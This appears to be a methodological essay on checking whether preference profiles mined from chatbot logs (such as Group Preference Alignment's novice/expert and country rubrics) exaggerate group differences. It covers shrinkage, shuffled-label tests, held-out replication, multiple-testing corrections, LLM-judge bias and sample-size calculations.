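Giving every country the same demographic make-up hardly reduced the differences, so they don't arise mainly because some countries have more graduates, for example. However, the score averages many answers, which cancels out individual quirks and makes consistent national differences stand out, so country would usually explain less of the variation in answers to a single question. For most of the models, country also explained much less of the variation on 21 questions about personal values, such as the importance of tradition or security. Countries seem to differ more in their views on specific public issues than in what people value in general.

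The results from Europe and from Community Alignment are compatible because French and Brazilian users, for example, may disagree about politics but still want similar productivity tips. National values should matter more when a request touches on religion, family or politics, and a developer can check the logs to see how common such requests are.

The best case for a large difference between novices and experts comes from research on teaching. In 2003, Slava Kalyuga, John Sweller and colleagues named the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps novices becomes useless or harmful as learners gain knowledge. They argue that a worked example helps novices because having to work out every step leaves them little attention for learning the method, whereas experts already know the method and must use attention to reconcile the example with it. In an experiment with trade apprentices,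 worked examples were better than problem-solving for beginners, but problem-solving became better as the apprentices gained experience.

Prior knowledge can have a large effect on whether assistance helps learners. In 2025, Leonard Tetzlaff and colleagues combined the results of 60 experiments involving nearly 6,000 participants. With more assistance, learners with little prior knowledge did about 0.5 standard deviations better, while those with more knowledge did about 0.4 standard deviations worse. This evidence, which doesn't come from chat logs, supports GPA's finding that experts and novices want different levels of detail.

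But these experiments measured how much people learned, which can differ from what they like. In a 2019 study of physics classes at Harvard, Louis Deslauriers and colleagues found that students learned more from active exercises than from polished lectures but felt that they had learned less. Many chatbot users also aren't trying to learn. Experts and novices in a hurry may both want the corrected line of code. The large preference datasets here don't settle the matter, because Movva and colleagues excluded coding questions, and only 2.4% of the conversations that Petrova and colleagues collected involved technical assistance.

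Groups of users from different platforms also differ sharply. When Movva and colleagues compared the same features across datasets, jokes helped a response on Reddit and on LMArena, a site where the public compares chatbots, but hurt it in HH-RLHF, a dataset of paid annotators' judgements. An informal tone helped on LMArena but hurt more than any other feature compared in PRISM. These contrasts may reflect the setting rather than different tastes. Reddit users were voting on other people's comments, whereas PRISM participants had often asked about subjects such as abortion or religion, and the same person may enjoy a joke in one setting and not in the other.

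### What spread to assume

The shrinkage formula for correcting mined gaps uses $\tau$, the standard deviation of the real gaps across features, which can be roughly estimated from the spread (standard deviation) between individual annotators. If a grouping explains a share $R^2$ of the variance between annotators, and the two groups are equally large, the gap between their average effects is $2\sqrt{R^2}$ times the spread. With a share of 5%, the gap is 0.45 times the spread. That is 0.19 in log-odds, or about 5 percentage points, for prose against lists, and between 1 and 2.5 points for the other features in Community Alignment, whose spreads run from 0.07 to 0.22. The gaps recovered from the p-values were about the same size.

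These figures describe how often a group chooses a response with somewhat more of the feature. Groups can differ more in how many people prefer the feature even slightly, because someone with a mild preference still chooses against it much of the time. A developer should therefore compare a mined gap with a figure measured the same way.

The following starting values are for gaps in choices. The first two stay close to the measurements, while the last two are largely guesses:

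| Groups | Kind of feature | Starting value for $\tau$ (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, ethnicity or education | Style and content of everyday answers | 2 |
| Countries | Style and content of everyday answers | 3 |
| Parties, religions or countries | Positions on issues that divide them | 10 |
| Novices and experts | Amount of guidance and detail | 5–10 |

The choice of value matters a lot in a small sample. With 400 users per group, a value of 2 keeps about a quarter of each observed gap, while a value of 10 keeps nearly nine-tenths. If the political figure were used for age groups' taste in formatting, most of the chance differences would stay in the profile. Using the demographic figure for parties' views on abortion would erase real disagreement.

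When one feature is much more divisive than the rest, as prose was, a developer could replace the single value with an assumption that real gaps have a standard deviation of 2 points for 90% of features and 8 points for the other 10%. With 400 users per group, an observed gap of 8 points then implies a real gap of about 3. An observed gap of 12 implies a real gap of about 7, compared with 3 under the single value of 2. A developer who has counts for a broad list of features, including unremarkable ones, should estimate the spread from those counts and use the table only as a check.

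## What the published tests of Group Preference Alignment show

GPA produces scores, not counts, so a developer can't check its profiles against these starting values. Evidence on whether the profiles exaggerate has to come from Mondal and colleagues' tests. Those tests mostly measured whether people in a group would prefer tailored responses to untailored ones. Some results also provide evidence on whether the mined gaps exist and what happens when a model acts on them, but none measures the size of a gap.

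### Rubrics from random groups

In the most relevant test, Mondal and colleagues checked whether GPA finds differences where there are none by randomly shuffling the expertise labels and running the extraction again. If the shuffle is complete, the two groups differ only by chance, so every item in the resulting rubric is false.

For most intents, random labels produced fewer rubric items than the real labels did. In the first version of the paper, Mondal and colleagues shuffled the labels three times and reported that the number of valid items fell significantly, "often to zero". This is good evidence that GPA responds to the data rather than listing differences only because the prompt asks for them. But "often" and "most" imply that some random groups still got a profile. The text doesn't give the totals needed to estimate how many items could be there by chance. If the real labels gave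 ten items for an intent and random labels gave three, about three of the ten could be due to chance.

The test also used only three shuffles. Even if the labels meant nothing, the real labels would beat all three random sets about one time in four for any single intent, so the result depends on the pattern repeating across intents.

An LLM decided which items were valid, using a prompt that Mondal and colleagues don't print. The first version of the paper describes the items from shuffled labels as predominantly invalid, so the extraction step still returned items and the validity check rejected most of them. The published pseudocode for GPA has no such check, so in normal use those items could go into the rubric. The check may also favour stereotypes. An LLM might reject "experts want simpler definitions than novices" as implausible and accept "novices want more examples", even though both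 came from random groups.

Passing this test would not rule out measurement differences, because shuffling the labels removes both measurement differences and real ones. For example, the circular expertise labels could still produce a false item about depth that random labels would not.

A second result suggests that rubrics pick up chance differences. Mondal and colleagues extracted programming rubrics from samples of different sizes and compared GPA-CT with the untailored model. GPA-CT's win rate was 34% with 100 samples, 53% with 500, 56% with 1,000 and 57% with 2,000. An empty rubric would have left the responses unchanged and, if there were few ties, given a win rate of about 50%. The rubric from 100 samples therefore seems to have made responses worse, as one would expect if it consisted largely of chance differences. Mondal and colleagues conclude that GPA needs only about 1,000 examples,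 but they had fewer than that for Chinese writers.

### Deciding when to tailor

GPA should limit exaggeration because it writes a separate rubric for each intent and leaves a rubric empty when no aspect passes the threshold. Mondal and colleagues tested the threshold on ten programming prompts, tailoring a response only when a divergence score passed it. The first author, acting as an expert programmer, compared the tailored and untailored versions. The decision whether to tailor counted as correct if the author preferred the version it selected.

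| Threshold | Prompts tailored | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |

The first row supports the idea behind the empty rubric, because tailoring every response made three of the ten worse. But in the table, tailoring increases with the threshold, which is the opposite of what the algorithm should produce. GPA keeps an aspect if its score is above the threshold, so a higher threshold should mean less tailoring, and a threshold of 5, the top score, should mean none. Mondal and colleagues may have reversed the scale, in which case the best settings for the algorithm might be 2 and 3 instead of 3 and 4.

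The rows also can't all come from one set of verdicts. If all ten decisions were correct at a threshold of 4, the author preferred the tailored version for exactly seven prompts, but if all ten were correct at a threshold of 3, the number was exactly six. The verdict on at least one prompt must have changed, or a tie must have counted both ways. With ten prompts and one judge who helped design the method, the study can't show that the threshold reliably keeps out small differences.

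The education results suggest that GPA may produce a rubric of differences even when two groups want similar things. The first version of the paper lists aspects on which experts and novices supposedly differ in education, but GPA-CT beat the untailored model there by only about 53% to 47%. Mondal and colleagues suggest that novices and experts respond similarly to GPA-CT's answers in this domain. If the two groups do want similar things, the rubric should have been close to empty. The narrow margin could also mean that the untailored model was already serving both groups well. In the same version, Mondal and colleagues acknowledge that meaningful rubrics are hard to extract when preferences overlap across groups.

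### Win rates and the role-playing judge

Most of the paper's results are win rates. GPT-4o reads a conversation and two responses, with instructions to imagine itself as, say, a novice user in the programming domain, and picks the response it would prefer. Mondal and colleagues present each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first option. The table gives wins and losses for the Llama model, in percent, with ties making up the rest:

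| Group | GPA-CT against untailored | GPA-FT against untailored | GPA-CT against static | GPA-FT against static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice programmers | 66 / 25 | 71 / 26 | 56 / 37 | 67 / 32 |
| Expert programmers | 57 / 42 | 53 / 41 | 57 / 41 | 60 / 40 |
| US writers | 46 / 54 | 55 / 27 | 67 / 31 | 85 / 15 |
| Chinese writers | 59 / 24 | 55 / 21 | 52 / 32 | 28 / 55 |

The tailored responses usually win. Exceptions include GPA-CT for American writers and, with Google's Gemma model, GPA-CT for experts, which lost 45% to 54%. Mondal and colleagues infer from the lower win rates for experts and Americans that the untailored models already suit those groups better.

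A high win rate doesn't show that a profile is accurate. Suppose 60% of novices prefer step-by-step answers, and the tailored model always gives them while the untailored model never does. Real novices would choose the tailored response 60% of the time. GPT-4o, the judge, has little information about the user beyond the word "novice" and the conversation, so it may choose the step-by-step answer nearly every time because it fits a stereotype of novices. It could do the same even if only 50% of novices preferred such answers. GPT-4o also labelled the users, interpreted their reactions and extracted the rubrics, so the same assumptions about novices could affect every stage.

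This kind of judge comes from *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024), which tested it against real people's choices. GPT-4 was given a description of a person and predicted which of two responses that person preferred. It was right 72.5% of the time on average across four datasets, where guessing would score 50%. On OpinionQA, a set of American survey questions, it was right 63.5% of the time. The judge in the step-by-step example, which gives every novice the majority's preference, would be right 60% of the time.

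Dong and colleagues improved the results by having GPT-4 rate its certainty. When the rating was 80 or more out of 100, accuracy was 80% on OpinionQA and 91% on PRISM. Mondal and colleagues do the same with a cutoff of 75, which turns GPA-CT's loss among American writers into a narrow win, 54% to 46%. But Dong and colleagues were supplying much fuller descriptions of people. When they gave GPT-4 only a person's religion, the number of confident answers on OpinionQA fell from 480 to 10, of which four were right. On PRISM, many answers were still confident and accurate, which they attribute to one response being plainly better than the other, whoever was choosing.

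Some of GPA's wins could likewise reflect better answers in general. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark, the fine-tuned novice model beat the original model by 10 percentage points, and the fine-tuned expert model beat it by 5. The novice model won by 45 points when GPT-4o played a novice, so general quality probably doesn't explain most of that margin. For experts the margin was only about 13 points, and general quality could explain a larger share of it.

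Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, found that LLM judges also reward responses that only look personal. They told a model to write as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about the user. The judge's average personalisation score rose from 1.9 to 8.9 on a ten-point scale. When the judge had a list of traits to check against, the score rose only from 4.9 to 5.5. GPA's judge has a group label to check against, so the smaller increase is probably the better estimate of its bias.

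Their benchmark removes the advantage of stereotypes by assigning preferences at random. Each simulated user has a way of writing, such as enthusiastic, and a hidden table links it to a preference, such as liking or disliking persuasive answers. The reward for a response $y$ is

$$r = \sum_j p_j J_j(y)$$

where $p_j$ is how much the user likes quality $j$ (negative for a dislike) and $J_j(y)$ is the judge's score for how strongly the response shows it. Each $p_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive, so a model that ignores the user's history scores zero on average, however biased the judge is. A method can only do better by learning the links from the data. A developer could test GPA in this way by giving simulated novices and experts random preferences and checking whether the extraction finds them. The test would show whether GPA learns from conversations, though not what real novices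 want.

The static comparison in the table comes closest to separating evidence from stereotype. The static model describes what a novice would expect without seeing any conversations, then follows that description. GPA-CT beat it in all four groups, which suggests that the conversations added something. However, Llama wrote the static descriptions, while GPT-4o, which was also the judge, wrote GPA's rubrics. GPT-4o's stereotypes might score higher than Llama's even without any data. A fairer comparison would have GPT-4o write a description for each intent without seeing any conversations.

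### Rubrics from other countries

Mondal and colleagues also tried each country's rubric on prompts from the others, with 50 prompts per country and the same kind of judge. They report these win rates, apparently all against the untailored model:

| Prompts from | US rubric | Indian rubric | Chinese rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64.1% | 42.3% | 39.5% |
| India | 28.8% | 61.8% | 48.3% |
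| China | 41.8% | 51.3% | 58.2% |

(The column heading in the paper could also mean that the rubrics competed directly, in which case a group's own rubric usually lost, but the explanation beside it supports the first reading.)

Each group's own rubric did best, so the gains don't come from adding just any set of rules. This comparison controls for general quality, but it can't rule out stereotypes, because a rubric that caricatures American taste should also win when GPT-4o plays an American and lose when it plays an Indian. If anything, exaggerating the differences would make the pattern stronger.

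With 50 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 7 points, so the Chinese and Indian rubrics' results on Chinese prompts are hard to tell apart. The US rubric's 64.1% also seems inconsistent with the 45.5% that GPA-CT scored against the untailored model in the main test.

The Indian and Chinese results may be similar partly because the rubrics that Mondal and colleagues print contrast each country with the United States. The US–India entry on continuing a story is nearly identical to the US–China entry on script outlines and action-packed continuations. Indian and Chinese users may really share this taste, or both entries may mostly describe preferences that the LLM associates with non-American users.

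### What human judges preferred

The tests that best address the worry about stereotypes used judges who belonged to the groups. Two Americans and two Indians judged 40 writing conversations. For programming, two novices from introductory courses and four computer science PhD students each saw 30 prompts. Each prompt came with two unlabeled responses in random order, one written for novices and one for experts, and participants chose the one that better suited their needs. This design avoids both the role-playing judge and the circular expertise labels, because participants judged for themselves and their experience was known independently of any conversation.

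| Group | Agreement with GPT-4o | Agreement between people (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Indian | 78.5% | 0.79 |
| American | 68.5% | 0.65 |
| Novice | 81.2% | 0.77 |
| Expert | 73.5% | 0.72 |

GPT-4o's predictions agreed fairly well with these people's choices. If those choices depended mainly on expertise, such agreement would be unlikely from a model that badly misrepresented novices. But agreement could also be high because novices and experts alike recognised the better answer. To tell which explanation is right, we need the share of each group that chose the responses written for it. Mondal and colleagues planned to measure this share and say that both groups predominantly preferred the responses written for them, but they report only the agreement figures.

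If all six participants leaned towards their own group's version, that would be reasonable evidence of a real gap, because it would happen at most about one time in 46 if novices and experts had the same tastes. It would be much weaker evidence of how common the preference is. Both novices in the study could plausibly lean that way even if only a quarter of all novices did, so the study can't show that a rubric describes novices in general. The prompts may also have made the contrast sharper than in normal use. The instructions give "What is a loop in Python?" as an example, which few PhD students in computer science would need to ask.

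The study had no Chinese participants, so no humans checked the Chinese rubrics. Outsiders' guesses about Chinese users' preferences would not have been an adequate substitute. When Dong and colleagues asked crowdworkers to predict other people's answers to 300 survey questions, the majority vote of three workers was right 63.3% of the time, about the same as GPT-4.

### Responses that had dissatisfied users

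One test uses real complaints instead of role play. Mondal and colleagues took programming responses that had dissatisfied users and generated new ones. They gave GPT-4o the original response and the user's complaint, and had it choose which of two new responses would avoid that complaint. GPA-CT beat the untailored model by 70% to 29% and the static model by 77% to 21%.

Under the prompt, the judge must ignore the user's expertise, which reduces the risk of stereotyping, but must also pick the response that is "very different" from the one the user disliked. A rubric pushes responses away from the usual style, so a more extreme rubric may score better whether or not it suits the user. The test therefore can't detect a model that turns a modest gap in preferences into a large gap in behaviour.

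A related comparison, in which GPT-4o judged whether each new response would satisfy the user more than the disliked original, gave more modest results. GPA-CT won 49% of the time and lost 25%, while the untailored model won 43% and lost 52%. Telling the model to write for a novice or an expert, without a mined rubric, gave 43% wins and 25% losses. Much of the improvement over the untailored model therefore didn't require searching for group differences.

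### Whether anyone measured the gaps again

Mondal and colleagues set aside a tenth of each dataset for testing. They give the size of each dataset in conversations and don't say whether they kept each user's conversations together, so the same person may have contributed to both parts. If so, a rubric could capture the habits of a few heavy users and appear to work because the test conversations came from the same people.

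The published tests used the held-out conversations only as prompts for new responses. None measured whether novices and experts in those conversations still differed on each feature in the rubric, or by how much. For the Copilot data, the held-out tenth would contain about 220 expert and 580 novice conversations. If each came from a different user and showed whether that user favoured a feature, the standard error of the gap between the two groups would be about 4 percentage points. That would be small enough to distinguish a gap of 20 points from one of 5, although splitting the conversations by intent and excluding those without a satisfaction label would make the estimates less precise.

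## How to check a profile on users it was not built from

A developer can find out how much of a mined gap came from chance by measuring the same feature in users not used in the mining. Data miners have long used this check on other kinds of patterns. Webb (2007), in *Discovering Significant Patterns*, showed why it is needed, using 100 artificial datasets, each with 10,000 records of 100 unrelated yes/no variables. A program searched each dataset for the 1,000 strongest rules of the form "records with A and B tend to have C". It found 1,000 every time, even when each rule had to pass an ordinary significance test. Webb then had the program search half of the records and tested its rules on the other half, allowing for the number of tests, and no rule passed in any dataset.

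The eight steps below adapt this idea to preference profiles. They share an invented example in which a developer has data from 2,000 novice and 2,000 expert programmers and mines the data from half of each group.

### 1. Split by user before extracting anything

The developer randomly assigns each user, with all of their conversations, to either the discovery data or the held-out data. This prevents a heavy user from contributing to a gap in the discovery data and then helping to confirm it in the held-out data.

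Duplicates cause the same problem. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents HypotheSAEs, a method for finding features of texts that predict an outcome. One of its datasets came from experiments in which a website showed visitors different headlines for the same article. Some headlines appeared in several experiments, so identical headlines could end up on both sides of the split even if each experiment stayed on one side. The researchers had to rule this out separately. In chat logs, a class of students pasting in the same assignment could have the same effect.

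The split also has to come before anyone tunes a prompt or a threshold, since tuning on all the data would let the held-out users influence the profile. Holding out more users makes the measured gaps more precise but leaves fewer users for finding features. Webb held out half of the data, while Mondal and colleagues held out a tenth. With 2,000 users per group, the gap on a feature that half of users favour has a standard error of 5 points if a tenth are held out and 2.2 points if half are.

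### 2. Freeze the features and score them blind

Before opening the held-out data, the developer fixes the wording of every feature and records which group is supposed to favour it. Otherwise a vague entry such as "vivid, personal engagement" could be reinterpreted to fit whatever the new users like. A person or a model then records which features each held-out user favours, without knowing the user's group. This guards against the annotator's expectations creating a false gap between the groups.

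*Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that does much of this for any two collections of text. GPT-3 reads samples from both and proposes differences, a smaller model tests each proposal on the first half of the texts, and crowdworkers check selected findings on the second half. When the researchers compared people's descriptions of happy moments, they found that women mentioned children or family more often than men did. They warn that such a finding could arise solely because crowdworkers associate women's activities with family. Hiding the writer's gender helps only partly, because the text may reveal it.

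A chatbot developer can avoid most of this problem by assessing the response and the user's reaction separately, so that nobody has to interpret the user's own words. An annotator who sees only the response can mark whether it gives step-by-step guidance, and a thumbs-up or rating can show whether the user liked it.

Mixing in decoys, features that the mining never selected, also helps show how readily the annotator says yes. In their study of preference datasets, Movva and colleagues had a language model compare people's stated reasons for a choice with the features on which the two responses differed. It found a match for 60% of the reasons, but it also matched 33% of them to randomly chosen features on which the responses didn't differ.

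The annotator should score the words that will appear in the profile, because some methods select a numerical signal first and name it afterwards. HypotheSAEs selects artificial neurons and has a language model describe them. Let $S(Z)$ be how much the outcome differs between texts that activate the neuron and texts that don't, and $S(\hat{Z})$ the same difference for texts that do and don't fit the description. Movva and colleagues prove that

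$$|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)| \le \frac{1-\min(\text{recall},\ \text{precision})}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\ \Pr[Z=0])}$$

where recall and precision measure how well the neuron and the description agree. If both are 90%, and the neuron and the description each apply to a tenth of the texts, naming the neuron can change the difference by up to 11 points.

### 3. Compare the held-out gap with the discovery gap

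For each feature $j$ in the profile, let $d_j$ be the gap in the discovery data and $h_j$ the gap in the held-out data, counted as negative if it has reversed. The replication ratio of the whole profile is

$$R = \frac{\sum_j h_j}{\sum_j d_j}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the gaps kept their full size on average, and a ratio of 0 means that they vanished. The developer in the example gets these results, in percentage points:

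| Feature | Favoured more by | Discovery gap | Held-out gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step guidance | Novices | 22 | 19 | 0.86 |
| Technical depth | Experts | 21 | 20 | 0.95 |
| Short answers | Experts | 19 | 18 | 0.95 |
| Everyday analogies | Novices | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| Diagrams | Novices | 7 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Whole profile | | 79 | 67 | 0.85 |

To get an interval, the developer draws users at random from the held-out data, with replacement, until each group reaches its original size. The developer includes all of each drawn user's conversations, so the interval accounts for some users having many more conversations than others. The developer then recalculates the ratio, repeats the draw and calculation a few thousand times, and reports the range of the middle 95% of results. For diagrams, the interval for the held-out gap is about −3 to 5 points, which excludes the 7-point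 gap in the discovery data but not a small real difference.

The same annotator must score both halves. Otherwise, a change in the measured difference may come from the change of annotator. Zhong and colleagues had a model score the first half and people score the second. They measured differences on a scale where 1 means that a statement fits every text in one collection and none in the other. Reviews of a low-cost subsidiary of Air Canada complained about legroom more than reviews of the main airline did, by 0.38 according to the model and 0.16 according to the people. Over the five findings that the paper describes in detail, the differences measured by people add up to 45% of those measured by the model.

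Luck in the first half can't explain much of this drop, because the original differences were about 6 to 18 standard errors from zero. Either the model overstated the differences or the people's noisier answers understated them, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

### 4. Shuffle the labels and rerun everything

A held-out test shows which features fail, but not how many the pipeline would report if the groups were the same. To find out, the developer assigns the group labels to users at random, reruns the whole extraction and records the number of features and the size of their gaps. This has to happen many times. If $b$ out of $B$ shuffles produce at least as many features as the real labels did, the p-value is

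$$\frac{1+b}{1+B}$$

Mondal and colleagues used three shuffles, which can't give a p-value below 0.25. With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. In the running example, if the search covered 200 features, the largest gap produced by chance would average nearly 7 points, so the 7-point gap for diagrams would look unremarkable.

Chance features tend to occur together, so their average number isn't enough. If "more diagrams" gets into a profile by chance, "more visual aids" probably will too. In two of Webb's experiments with artificial data, most runs produced no false rules, but the runs that produced any averaged 2.4 in one experiment and 4.2 in the other.

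This step is especially important with language models because they can describe a difference between almost any two sets of texts. In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) divided 20 bills from the US Congress arbitrarily into two sets and had GPT-4.1 describe how the sets differed. They scored each description against the real differences in the data, giving 1 for the same difference, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. Descriptions of the arbitrary sets averaged 0.28 to 0.40, compared with about 0.74 for descriptions based on correctly chosen examples.

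Repeating the extraction can be expensive. With ten minibatches per group, GPA would need 9,900 model calls for 99 shuffles of a single intent. HypotheSAEs is much cheaper. One run on speeches from Congress cost $1.29, so 99 more would cost about $130.

Shuffling needs artificial data in which the hypothesis under test is true, a limitation Webb explains in discussing an earlier version of the method. Random labels simulate groups with no difference, so shuffling can't test whether a gap is larger than some minimum, such as 7 points, but the held-out interval can.

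### 5. Correct for the number of features, then shrink

If a profile has enough features, some will pass a held-out test by luck. Holm's procedure, which Webb recommends, limits the chance of even one false pass to 5%. It sorts the $n$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $0.05/n$, the next with $0.05/(n-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first failure. In the example, every feature except diagrams passes easily.

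Testing on held-out data requires a much smaller correction, because $n$ is only the number of features in the profile. A developer who tests on the discovery data has to correct for every candidate in the search. In Webb's artificial datasets, that meant 12.3 billion possible rules, so a rule needed a p-value below 0.000000000004. Webb argues that Bay and Pazzani's contrast-set algorithm corrects too little because it discards patterns with small differences and then counts only the ones it tests. The discarded patterns were also part of the search, and those that remain are the most likely to pass by chance.

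HypotheSAEs produced 20 hypotheses for each of three datasets and made this kind of correction when testing them. A language model marked which held-out texts fitted each hypothesis, and 45 of the 60 hypotheses passed, compared with 20 to 24 for three other methods. The 15 that failed may still be true, because the test used one regression for all 20 hypotheses from a dataset, and two that overlap can each make the other look unnecessary.

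Such corrections are not yet routine. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) lists four common ways to validate the features that such methods identify, from reading examples to correlating features with task labels, and finds that none of them limits the share of false discoveries.

A developer may accept a few false entries in return for missing fewer real ones. Zhong and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those that pass, and set the limit at 10%. Of the 21 findings they tested, 13 passed. They had picked those 21 from the 3,296 their system produced, partly because they expected them to pass, so 13 out of 21 isn't the system's success rate.

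Shrinkage is still useful after a held-out test, because dropping the features that fail selects features a second time. Suppose many features have a real gap of 3 points and the developer tests each on 1,000 new users per group. About a quarter will reach significance at the usual 5% level, and the held-out gaps of that quarter will average 5.7 points. The shrinkage formula, with $\tau$ set to 3 points, reduces that average to 3.7 points.

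### 6. Compare within tasks and screen for DIF

A gap caused by the mix of tasks will replicate in new users, because they bring the same mix. The developer should therefore calculate the held-out gap separately for each task and average the results, giving each task the same weight in both groups. In the example, this reduces the 18-point gap for short answers to 2 points, because experts asked for more quick fixes, and novices wanted short answers to quick fixes just as often.

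The developer can also allow for tasks during the search itself. Xu and colleagues adapt HypotheSAEs to do this. They give the example of language about national parks, which helps to predict a politician's party because public land is unevenly spread across the states. To remove such effects, they replace each feature value $z_i$ and each group label $y_i$ by its distance from the average for its category $g_i$:

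$$\tilde{z}_i = z_i - \bar{z}_{g_i} \qquad \tilde{y}_i = y_i - \bar{y}_{g_i}$$

The search then looks for features whose $\tilde{z}$ predicts $\tilde{y}$, which can happen only if the groups differ within categories. The method also gives rare categories more weight. In tests with known answers, when the relevant topics were rarest, it scored 0.73 for similarity to the true differences, compared with 0.39 for the ordinary search and 0.35 for arbitrary sets of texts.

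Averaging over tasks can hide a difference that changes direction from one task to another. If novices want more detail than experts when debugging but less when choosing a software library, the average difference may be zero. Xu and colleagues let each feature have a different effect in each category, and in their tests only that version recovered such differences. That version needs more data because it estimates many more effects. With a small sample, the developer can at least report the gap between groups for each common task.

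If people have rated fixed pairs of responses, the developer can also screen the pairs for differential item functioning (DIF), using anchors chosen in advance from outside the mined features.

### 7. Report frequency and overlap

For each feature that survives, the developer reports the share of each group that favours it, measured in the held-out data. This helps readers avoid mistaking a group's distinctive preferences for its typical ones. Movva and colleagues similarly list each feature's frequency alongside its effect on people's choices. On LMArena, refusing a request lowers a response's chance of winning by 31 points, but the feature occurs in only 16% of the data.

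In the running example, 59% of held-out novices favour step-by-step guidance, 31% favour diagrams and 12% favour everyday analogies. If these preferences are independent, about 2% of novices have all three and about 25% have none.

For a single yes/no preference, the overlap between two groups is 100% minus the gap, so a 19-point gap leaves an overlap of 81%. For the whole profile, the developer can train a classifier on the discovery data to guess a user's group from all of the features and test it on the held-out users. With two groups of equal size, a classifier that is right a share $a$ of the time implies that the overlap is at most

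$$2(1-a)$$

The true overlap may be smaller because a better classifier might tell the groups apart more often.

### 8. Test the profile on members of the group

A profile can be accurate and still not help anyone. The last step is to recruit novices and experts, establish their experience with a short quiz and let them bring their own requests. Each person sees two unlabelled responses and picks one. The first comes from a model using the novices' profile, and the second comes from one of two comparison models:

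- A model with a profile from shuffled labels shows how much people like specific instructions of any kind.
- A model with a profile of shared preferences, such as code that runs, shows whether the developer needed to look for differences at all.

To write the shared profile, the developer needs features that were not chosen because they differ between the groups. *Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to find them. A language model suggests features by comparing each text with a few random others, and the method keeps those that occur in at least 5% of the texts and best help another model reconstruct the texts. The method does not use group labels. The developer could then keep the features that most users in both groups favour.

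Experts should judge the novices' version too. If they like it as much as novices do, the profile has improved the responses in general and is weak evidence about novices in particular. Detecting a 55% win rate takes about 780 people, so it makes sense to drop doubtful features before this step.

The choice of comparison also matters in commercial tests. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, Sengupta, S I and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to search for features that make people fill in online forms. Their system suggested centring the form and giving it a soft shadow. In a randomised test on a large company's website, the new design brought in 15,100 sign-ups, compared with 3,400 for the existing page. The redesign worked, but without a third version that changed the form in some other way, we can't tell how much of the gain came from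 the features the system picked.

### How many users a check needs

Small gaps take a lot of people to confirm. For a feature that a share $p$ of users favour, detecting a gap $\Delta$ with 80% power at the 5% level requires

$$n = \frac{2p(1-p)(1.96+0.84)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

users in each group. Power is the chance that the test will detect a gap that really exists. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a 3-point gap near 50%, $n$ is $0.5 \times 7.84/0.0009$, or about 4,400.

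| Real gap (points) | Users needed per group | Chance of detecting it with 400 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | Over 99% |
| 10 | 390 | 81% |
| 5 | 1,600 | 29% |
| 3 | 4,400 | 14% |

The 4,400 includes only held-out users, so a developer who mines half of the data needs twice as many in total. Correcting for testing ten features raises the 4,400 to about 7,400. Detecting a gap in a rare preference takes fewer users. For example, a gap between 12% and 9% takes about 1,600 per group.

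If a feature has a real gap of 3 points and the developer checks it on 400 users per group, the gap will fail to replicate six times out of seven, so a failure is very weak evidence that the gap isn't there. The problem is worse for small groups. GPA's held-out data would include about 80 conversations from Chinese writers. Even if each came from a different person, a test against the American conversations would detect a 3-point gap only 8% of the time, and it would show a gap 5% of the time if none existed.

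The confidence interval is more informative than the verdict. With 400 users per group, a held-out gap of 1 point has an interval of about −6 to 8. If the discovery gap was 12 points, the developer can conclude that the profile exaggerated the difference, but a real gap of 3 points is still quite possible. To justify dropping the feature, the developer needs evidence that the gap is too small to matter. If there is no real gap, showing that novices don't lead by 7 points or more takes about 630 users per group, again with 80% power.

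Averaging over the whole profile also helps, because chance errors in the individual gaps partly cancel. In the earlier search through 200 features with 400 users per group, the ten largest gaps averaged 9.5 points, but the real gaps behind them averaged 2.3. Another 400 users per group would be too few to confirm most of those features individually. But if the ten held-out gaps are independent, their average has a standard error of only 1.1 points. The replication ratio would then be around 0.24, with an interval from about 0 to 0.5, which is enough to show that the profile at least doubled the real differences. If the features had correlations of 0.3, the interval would reach about 0.7, and the sample would show that the profile exaggerates, but not by how much.

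### Alternatives to a single split

Splitting the users leaves fewer for finding features and fewer for measuring them. Webb compared splitting with testing on all the data and correcting for the whole search. Splitting found more rules on seven of ten real datasets, and the correction found more on the other three. Splitting did better when the search was large, as it usually is when a language model can propose any feature.

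Cross-fitting makes better use of the same users. The developer divides them into, for example, five parts, mines four, measures the resulting features in the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been held out once. With 400 users per group, cross-fitting mines 320 each time and eventually measures on all 400, whereas a half-and-half split mines 200 and measures on the other 200. However, cross-fitting produces five profiles, probably with different wording, so the average replication ratio describes the mining method more than any one profile. A feature that appears in only one of the five probably depends on a few users.

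Data thinning splits each measurement instead of the list of people. If a user mentions diagrams 12 times, and such counts follow a Poisson distribution, the developer can assign each mention to one of two parts by tossing a coin. The two resulting counts are statistically independent, so one can be used for mining and the other for testing. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (2023) reports that thinning and splitting gave nearly identical results in a large sample of similar, independent observations. Thinning did better in a small sample with one unusually influential observation, which a split has to put entirely on one side. *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) adds that splitting a dataset of the 50 US states allows conclusions only about the states held out. The same would apply to a study that treats each country as one observation.

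Thinning offers little for most preference profiles. A single yes/no answer can't be divided, and thinning the number of novices who favour a feature is equivalent to splitting the novices at random. Thinning also requires numbers, whereas GPA's language model takes text as input. Putting half of each user's conversations in each part isn't a substitute, because the same user's tastes would then appear in both.

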